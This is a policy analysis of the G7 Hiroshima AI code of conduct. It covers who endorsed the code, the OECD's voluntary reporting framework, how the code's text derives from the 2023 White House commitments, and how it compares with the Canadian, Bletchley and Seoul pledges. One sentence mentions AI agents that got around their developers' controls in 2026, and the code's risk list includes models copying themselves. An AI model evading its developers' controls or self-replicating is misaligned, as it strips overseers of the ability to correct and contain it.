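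The EU's AI Act addresses a different problem, which is that authors usually don't know what a company has trained on. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must name the main public datasets and list the websites they took the most material from, but can describe many other sources in general terms. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

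An author can learn from such a summary that a developer copied a certain website, but usually not whether her book was in the data. That is still more than she can expect under Action 11, where transparency is optional. If Anthropic had been required to name the pirate libraries it used, authors could have sued much earlier.

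## Which organizations endorsed the code

When the G7 leaders published the code on 30 October 2023, they called on developers to commit to applying it. The Hunton Privacy Blog, a law firm's blog, reported that the first signatories would be announced soon. But the code came out without a list of signatories, according to Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), and the G7 doesn't appear to have published one in the three years since.

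At least two developers endorsed the code in writing within a week of its release. Many more have described their practices to the OECD, and some have joined a supporters' group run by Japan. A company can present any of these steps as support for the code, but they involve very different commitments.

### The missing list

CAIDP's chronology of the Hiroshima process includes fairly minor ministerial statements but no announcement of signatories. At a meeting in Trento in March 2024, G7 ministers asked for ways to monitor organizations that "will commit to these outcomes on a voluntary basis". The future tense also suggests that no organization had formally signed by then.

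Practical reasons may explain why the G7 kept no register of endorsers. It has no permanent staff to keep one, and its presidency passes to another country every January. Japan had led the work on the code but had only two months left as president when the code came out. Italy then took over and concentrated on a way to monitor developers, which it asked the OECD to design.

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire in the summer of 2024 with 20 organizations from ten countries. None came from France or Italy. The *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024), a summary of the Italian presidency's work, includes a plan for a "brand" to identify organizations that take part in the reporting. The G7 first sought signatories but ended up with a list of organizations that had completed a questionnaire.

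### Two endorsements from 2023

Inflection AI, an American chatbot company, endorsed the code on the day it came out. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the company listed all eleven actions and wrote "we support them all". It also said the code "commits us" to establishing and upholding the highest standards, which is close to what the G7 leaders had asked for. Inflection said "a group of leading AI companies" also supported the code, but didn't name them.

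Anthropic followed on 5 November with *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023). It supported the code, "which will inform our development and deployment practices", alongside the White House commitments. Promising that the code will "inform" these practices is much weaker than promising that it will govern them, because it only commits Anthropic to taking the code into account. To show that Anthropic had broken this promise, a critic would have to prove that its staff never considered the code.

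Inflection's statement is stronger than Anthropic's, but it would be nearly as hard to enforce. Neither company set a date, named a person responsible or said what evidence it would publish. Anthropic also thought the code could become a baseline for good practice and national rules if governments and companies widely endorsed it. It is hard to tell whether they have, because there is no list of signatories.

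For most other large developers, the more useful evidence of support is what they have done since the OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025.

### What the OECD checks

The first version of the reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered the code's eleven actions. An organization answers in its own words and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full. OECD staff check that the organization is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they don't check whether the answers are true. Organizations that "commit" to the code and complete the questionnaire appear on a public list under the "HAIP Brand", named after the initials of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD warns that it doesn't endorse the practices of listed organizations or certify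 that they comply with the code.

This is the closest thing to an official list of signatories. But the rules don't mention a separate signature or declaration, so an organization apparently commits to the code by submitting its answers. *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, treats complying with the code and reporting on it as two choices, both voluntary.

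The Japanese government changed its description of the framework slightly before the launch. In December 2024, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described it in *News & Updates* as a mechanism for checking "the status of compliance" with the code. In February 2025, the ministry wrote "the status of the application" instead. This may just be a translator's choice, but the later wording is more accurate because nobody checks compliance.

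The OECD can remove an organization from the list if it gave inaccurate information or acted in a way "not in line with its submission". Suppose a company wrote that it promptly warns anyone whose systems its agents have entered, and then waited three months to warn someone. The OECD could delist it, although an outsider would probably have to find the discrepancy first. A company that reported having no policy on such warnings could stay on the list, because its submission would be accurate.

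An organization can also lose its place if it hasn't reported for over a year. The OECD seems fairly relaxed about this rule. When it launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026, more than a year after the first reports, it only "invited" organizations to update their reports annually.

### Who has reported

Thirteen companies had pledged to complete the questionnaire by the time it opened. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* names ten of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Salesforce and SoftBank. All ten published a report in 2025. The pledge was easy to fulfill, but outsiders could at least check whether each company had done so.

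The first 17 reports came out on 22 April 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 24. Japanese organizations wrote nine of these and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two apiece, and the other four came from South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark. The 25th came from the Indian company Infosys, according to slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (*広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告*, 2026). France, Italy and the United Kingdom, three of the seven countries that wrote the code, had no reporting organization of their own in the first round, although Google's DeepMind laboratory is based in London.

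The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced AI systems, but a much wider group has answered the questionnaire. Respondents include Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea and a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. The OECD's definition of an advanced AI system allows this wide participation because it covers almost any AI system. Bogen and colleagues quote it as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or content.

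The total of 25 is therefore a poor measure of support among the developers the G7 had in mind. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI clearly belong to that group. Several of the others, such as Israel's AI21 and Japan's Preferred Networks, trained their own language models but were not competing to build the most powerful ones.

The reports also vary widely in length. In Bogen and colleagues' table, Microsoft's has 60 pages, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28, Amazon's 23 and Anthropic's 10. Some developers answered mainly with links to documents they had already published, so a short report doesn't necessarily mean weak support. But the links make the reports harder to compare, and companies can later change the linked pages.

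Most of the answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming programs, for example, but rarely gave results, and most organizations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether an organization did something without asking how. A report is still more informative than a sentence of support, because it commits a named company to a public description of its practices that critics can quote if it turns out to be wrong.

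Companies also have commercial reasons to report. Salesforce, which sells software to other businesses, was one of the first to report. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Goldman (2026), the company's chief ethical and humane use officer, calls the fragmentation of national rules the main obstacle to responsible use of AI and wants a common framework. Bogen and colleagues point out that business customers can use the reports to compare suppliers. A company could find reporting useful for this reason even if it has no strong view of the code.

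### The second round

Version 2.0 is simpler to complete and has separate questions for companies that build models, those that build applications and those that only use them. By its launch in Paris on 28 May 2026, more than 50 organizations had pledged to complete it. Many were French, including the model developer Mistral AI and RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the Canadian developer Cohere had also pledged. Anthropic, Meta, IBM and xAI had not, though an organization can report without pledging first.

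By the end of September, 31 reports had arrived, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). That is six more than in the whole first round. Even if all 31 came from organizations that had pledged, at least 20 pledges were still unfulfilled. The OECD appears to have given late organizations more time. According to its page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it first planned to include reports received by 1 September in its next review, but the cutoff is now 15 January 2027.

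The new questionnaire combines tick boxes with written answers, so it is possible to count how many organizations claim to do something. Russo and Choi (2026) found in *Governing agentic AI* that 26 of the 31 organizations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight described assessments that also covered the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. These figures are still self-reported, but they would have been very difficult to extract from the free-form answers of 2025.

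Version 2.0 also loosens the link between reporting and the code. The OECD now invites organizations to describe how they manage risks and advance "trustworthy AI", and it welcomes companies that only use systems built by others. The questions are still based on the code's eleven actions, but a transport company that reports on its chatbot is hardly a signatory of a code for developers of the most advanced models.

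### Where the leading developers stand

The OECD designed the original questionnaire with help from a task force of 17 organizations, which it names in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The table shows which leading developers took part, which published a report in the first round, and which have joined the Partners' Community, Japan's group for companies and other organizations that support the Hiroshima process. It doesn't cover written endorsements like those of Inflection and Anthropic.

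| Developer | On the task force | Report in the first round | Partners' Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NEC, NTT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | No | No | Joined by February 2026 |
| Meta | Yes | No | Not a member in October 2025 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No; pledged to report in 2026 | Not a member in October 2025 |
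| Inflection AI | No | No | Not a member in October 2025 |
| xAI | No | No | Not a member in October 2025 |
| Chinese developers | No | No | None in October 2025 |

Meta's absence from the first round is the most surprising, because it had helped to shape the questions. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 task force members had reported, and they recommend stronger incentives, such as giving weight to good reports when governments buy AI systems. That proportion slightly overstates the members' reluctance, because the task force also included a French testing laboratory and the non-profit SaferAI, neither of which is the kind of developer the code is for.

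Inflection gave the code the fullest endorsement of 2023 but didn't report under it in the first round. Amazon has done everything in the table. Although such reports are often vague, Amazon's 23-page report is better evidence of whether the company followed the code than Inflection's statement is.

A developer with an empty row may still follow the code's actions. Neither IBM nor xAI published a report in the first round, but IBM did very well in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, while xAI did badly.

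Chinese developers probably couldn't have reported. To report, an organization must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China doesn't appear to meet any of these conditions. A Chinese company could still endorse the code in its own statement. But the OECD's list can't show whether companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba follow the code, and some of the most capable models that anyone can download come from China.

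### The Partners' Community

Japan launched the Partners' Community in February 2025 with 16 members. It had grown to 26 by October, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and to 38 by March 2026. Ten of the 26 October members were Japanese organizations or the Japanese branches of American companies, so the membership partly reflects Japan's own recruiting.

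Members support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima process, which is broader and vaguer than supporting the code. Many of them, such as the World Bank, the United Nations Development Programme and the OECD itself, don't develop AI models. CAIDP is a member too, although it told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give enough legal clarity to protect human rights, and it urged the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law.

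*「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, a summary of the group's 2026 plan from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the organizations due to share information on AI governance through seminars and websites. These activities are voluntary and mostly educational. They may well help a smaller company or a government with few AI specialists, but a developer could carry them out without changing how it tests or secures its models.

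### Governments

Countries that support the Hiroshima process have a separate group, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan set up in May 2024. In March 2026 it had 66 members, including the European Union, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). A little over half of them attended that month's meeting in Tokyo, nine at ministerial level. Members outside the G7 include India, Kenya, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, but China was not on the October 2025 list. The group may still be growing, since Azerbaijan talked with Japan in October 2026 about taking part in the Hiroshima process, according to Report's *Азербайджан обсудил с Японией участие в "Хиросимском процессе по ИИ"* (2026).

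Joining doesn't oblige a government to apply the code to its companies. Japan has gone further than most by building the G7's principles into its AI Guidelines for Business, which are voluntary. In December 2025 the Japanese government also adopted a guideline under its new AI law. It encourages companies that develop or provide AI products to draw on international norms, technical standards and other guidelines. The Hiroshima code is presumably one of those norms, but neither document makes it compulsory.

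The United States has become more critical. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas that don't fit American values. The plan listed the G7 among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks but didn't single out the Hiroshima code. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the one about cultural agendas fits the code less well, unless it refers to the passages on bias, human rights and democratic values, which the United States had agreed to in 2023.

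Despite the criticism, the United States hasn't withdrawn. It was still on the Friends Group's list three months later, and in December 2025 the G7's digital ministers, meeting in Montréal, recognized the reporting framework and the interest in its "continued uptake". In September 2026 the administration arranged its own accord with six companies, so it isn't against voluntary promises as such. The Action Plan doesn't seem to have deterred American developers either. Ten months after it came out, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all promised to report again.

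## How the code relates to the other pledges of 2023

Much of the code's wording comes from eight promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Three months later the G7 turned all eight into actions in the code, often keeping whole phrases. Researchers have since checked what the companies did about their promises, and some of the results also apply to the code.

### The other pledges

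Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the White House commitments in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

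The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers only generative models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", such as a successor to GPT-4. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a new model is released. On the first reading, the promises would by now cover many models, including cheap ones, while on the second they would cover only a model more powerful than every competitor. The White House changed the test for the September group to models more powerful than the company's own best. That made sense for a company like Adobe, which might never have the most powerful model in the industry.

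The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) announced a voluntary code for generative AI in Montréal on 27 September 2023. The code sets separate duties for developers and for organizations that manage a system's operation, and stricter duties for systems open to the public. The Government of Canada (2023) lists 46 signatories, including BlackBerry, Mastercard and Quebec's real estate broker regulator. Six of them, including the bank CIBC and the chipmaker Intel, joined in March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). None of the seven companies from the first round of White House pledges is on the list. A bill that would have created binding rules died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative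 AI in Canada*.

Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed on a declaration about the risks of the most capable models (UK Government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) assigns developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but gives them no specific tasks. It mentions codes of conduct as a possible area for cooperation but does not name the G7 code, published two days earlier.

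The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. It wanted them to cover nine areas, according to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which links to policies from the seven companies in the first White House round. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, which the government issued on 27 October, lists only six companies, omitting Inflection. The government published its own suggestions the same day, including that developers should decide in advance which dangerous abilities would make them slow down or pause. A rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted 42 suggested practices and found that the leading companies were not meeting them.

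On the summit's second day, ten countries, the EU and nine companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) says that governments should ensure outside tests take place before and after release, and that they plan to invest in their own ability to run them. No company promised access to a particular model, but Anthropic said that technical staff at the UK's AI Safety Institute, launched as part of this effort, had already been privately testing models, including Anthropic's.

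| Pledge | Who promised | To whom | Which models | Names published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7 companies | US government | Generative models more powerful than the industry's best | Yes |
| White House, September 2023 | 8 more companies | US government | Generative models more powerful than the company's own best | Yes |
| Canada's code, September 2023 | 46 organizations, some of which joined later | Canadian government | General-purpose generative AI | Yes |
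| Companies' safety policies, October 2023 | 7 companies | UK government | Frontier AI | Yes |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Any organization that chooses to endorse it | Nobody in particular | "The most advanced AI systems" | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Each other | Mainly frontier AI | Yes |
| Bletchley agreement on testing, November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 9 companies | Each other | The next generation of models | Yes |

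The Hiroshima code is the only one of these pledges without a published list of names, so readers can't tell which developers have accepted it. It had the support of seven governments and the EU and was open to developers anywhere, whereas the companies in the White House pledge had made their promises to only one government. Inflection AI saw the code mainly as a way to make the White House promises apply "not just in the US but globally". That is a fair description of what the G7 did with the text, but the companies' signatures on the White House promises didn't carry over to the code.

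### What the G7 took from the White House text

Each White House commitment has a counterpart among the code's actions. The quotations in the table come from the passages that correspond most closely.

| White House commitment | Action in the code | White House wording | Code's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 1 | "will ensure that they give significant attention" to listed risks | "commit to devote attention" to them "as appropriate" |
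| 2. Sharing information | 4 | "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" | "should establish or join mechanisms" |
| 3. Protecting weights | 6 | Access only for "those whose job function requires it" | "limited access" |
| 4. Letting outsiders report flaws | 2 | "commit to establishing" bounties, contests or prizes, or to covering AI in existing bounty programs | "encouraged to consider" them |
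| 5. Marking content | 7 | "will also develop tools or APIs" for checking content | "should also endeavor to develop tools or APIs" |
| 6. Public reports | 3 | "commit to publish reports" | "should include publishing transparency reports" |
| 7. Research on risks | 8 | "commit generally to" advancing safety research | "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" |
| 8. Society's challenges | 9 | "agree to support research and development" | "Prioritize the development" of such systems |

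The copying is easiest to see in the list of risks under Action 1. Five of the seven risks come from the White House list, and the entry on hacking is nearly identical, including the statement that such abilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The entry on weapons repeats the White House phrase "development, design, acquisition, or use" but omits the comma after "design". The code's awkward phrase "Risks from models of making copies of themselves" is easier to understand beside the original, "The capacity for models to make copies of themselves".

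One of the code's most precise rules, the "robust insider threat detection program" in Action 6, also comes from the White House commitments, as does its benchmark, the protection a company gives its trade secrets. Both texts call for provenance data to include "an identifier of the service or model that created the content", but neither requires it to identify the user. The four parts the code suggests for a transparency report match the White House list and appear in the same order.

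The Canadian code seems to have contributed as well. Action 5 of the G7 code calls for "policies, procedures, and training to ensure that staff are familiar with their duties", and Canada's code uses the same words. Both texts also cover assessing cybersecurity risks, keeping records of reported incidents and managing the quality of training data, none of which the White House text specifically requires. Canada's code came out a month before the G7's, but Canadian officials were involved in both, so the shared wording could have originated in either. The G7 didn't adopt Canada's more demanding rules for public systems, such as independent audits before release, a free tool for detecting generated content and a published description of the types of training data.

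### What the G7 added

Three actions have no dedicated counterpart among the White House commitments: Action 5 on governance policies, Action 10 on technical standards and Action 11 on data. The White House text mentions standards only in connection with other subjects, such as red-teaming and marking content, and intellectual property only as something AI companies own, like their model weights. It doesn't address the copyright of writers whose work is in the training data, which Action 11 encourages developers to respect.

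The code also refers to human rights in its preamble and in several actions, while the White House text never mentions them. Two of the code's seven risks are new: chain reactions, and threats to democratic values and human rights. Under the code, developers should monitor their systems after release and report incidents. The White House text calls for them to share information about risks but does not mention incidents.

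The code is broader than the White House commitment on marking content. The White House commitment covers only sound and images, and it exempts material that people can easily tell is artificial, such as the standard voice of an AI assistant. Action 7 of the code also covers text and has no such exemption.

### What the G7 loosened or left out

The biggest change is to bounties. The White House text commits companies to having a program that rewards people for finding flaws in their AI, while Action 2 only encourages them to consider one. The limit on access to weights is also vaguer. The White House text restricts access to employees whose jobs require it, which an auditor could check against a staff list, but the code's "limited access" could mean ten people or a thousand.

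The phrase "as appropriate" occurs only twice in the eight White House commitments. The code's eleven actions contain nineteen qualifiers of this kind, in a text roughly twice as long. The code's verbs are also weaker. The White House could use "commit" because it was dealing with particular companies that had agreed to the text. The G7 was writing for organizations that had not yet agreed to anything, so it could only tell them what they should do. This difference does not explain why developers need to look for the listed risks only "as appropriate".

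The White House wanted companies to share information about "attempts to circumvent safeguards", without specifying whose attempts. The G7 inserted "by AI actors". That edit has aged badly because it leaves out the agents that got around their developers' controls in 2026, which the original wording would have covered.

The G7 left out the White House text's promise to empower trust and safety teams, the employees who deal with abuse of a company's products. It also dropped a qualification that had helped companies, under which reports should include tests for dangerous abilities only as far as it is responsible to publish them. Action 3 has no such exception, although the report contents it lists are only examples.

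### Why the overlap matters

The overlap shows that much of the code's text was American, although the idea of a joint code may well have been European. The European Commission proposed a code in May 2023, when it was uncertain whether the Americans would support one. By July the White House was promising to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct", and by September it had consulted 20 countries on its own commitments, including all the other G7 members.

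Anthropic and Inflection both said in their endorsements that the code builds on the White House commitments. Both had signed those commitments, so they were well placed to recognize them in the code. But they also had something to gain from the comparison, because a code that mostly repeats a company's existing promises is easy to support. The wording of the two texts is better evidence than the companies' statements, and it also suggests that the code builds on the commitments.

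Critics can hold some companies to promises they made to the White House that overlap with the code, without proving that those companies endorsed the code itself. Meta, for example, didn't report on its practices in the first round of the OECD's questionnaire, but it did promise the White House an insider-threat program in almost the same words as Action 6. Critics can't do this with Mistral AI or xAI, which made no promises to the White House in 2023, or on copyright or governance policies, which the White House text doesn't cover.

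### How well companies kept their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check of whether companies kept their promises to the White House. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the text, such as whether a company has an insider-threat program. They scored all 16 signatories, including Apple. A company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers scored everything separately, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

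The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights by either of the two averages the paper gives, 17% and 23%. The averages differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed tables but appears in the introduction among the companies with zero. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment.

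A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. The researchers gave no credit for anything a company had kept private, and the companies had promised public reports on their models, not on their security. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so companies can publish something about their security without helping thieves.

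Marking content had the highest average score, 92%, but companies that make no audio or image models got a full score by default. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%. The researchers scored what companies had documented and didn't test their output. Rijsbosch and colleagues found far less marking when they tested 50 image generators, but their sample included many small companies that had made no pledges to the White House, so the two results don't contradict each other.

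It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the others. The seven companies that signed first scored higher than the September group, even though both had more than a year to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway.

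### How far the scores apply to the code

The results apply most directly where the G7 copied the text. The indicator for an insider-threat program fits Action 6 as well as the White House commitment, and the body of the paper credits only Anthropic with meeting it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming for all the risks on the White House list. The code's list contains those risks and more, so probably no other company in the study could have shown from its public documents that it had tested for everything in Action 1. A company could still have replied that some of the risks weren't relevant to its models.

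Where the G7 weakened a promise, a low score is weaker evidence that a company isn't following the code. According to the paper, eight of the 16 companies scored zero on bounties and other ways of letting outsiders report flaws. That is a poor result for companies that had committed to such programs, but it wouldn't put them in breach of Action 2. The study has no indicators for Actions 5, 10 and 11 as such, or for marking text. It also ends before the OECD's first reports and before Anthropic described its stricter security in May 2025. A company's total score therefore doesn't measure how well it follows the code.

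The study gives reason to doubt that companies that aren't publicly listed would do better. These 16 had made specific public promises to the US government, and researchers could find evidence for only about half of them. A company that endorsed the softer G7 code without being listed would have even less reason to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them and require companies to report publicly on what they have done. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments, including those under the G7 code, next to the actions it has taken.

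### What the Seoul commitments added

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were international and had a published list of signatories. The sixteen original signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organizations had joined by February 2025.

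Much of the Seoul text had appeared in earlier pledges. One paragraph in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists all eight White House subjects in their original order and describes them as current best practice. It limits marking to "audio or visual content", as the White House did, but uses the G7's phrase "the world's greatest challenges". The Hiroshima code isn't mentioned.

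The main addition was risk thresholds. Each company had to set the level at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen that level, and give specific examples. For instance, a developer might decide not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus unless its safeguards reliably prevented this. The text also says that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The code's nearest equivalent is the duty to avoid "unreasonable risks", a standard that nobody can measure.

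The other addition was a deadline for companies to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Readers could then check which companies had published one. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed policies from at least ten of the original sixteen companies, and METR (2025) noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. This is a much clearer record than anyone can assemble for the code's first fifteen months, although a published framework may still be weak.

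The companies set their own thresholds, so two companies could choose very different ones. Governments at Seoul agreed to work on shared thresholds and hoped to have proposals before the French summit, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Under the Seoul text, companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

Anthropic explained its decision when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. But its remaining promises to delay are hard to reconcile with another sentence in the Seoul text, in which companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic could argue that its right to revise its approach covers this too. Critics can still cite that sentence against Anthropic, whereas the Hiroshima code's eleven actions contain no comparable commitment.
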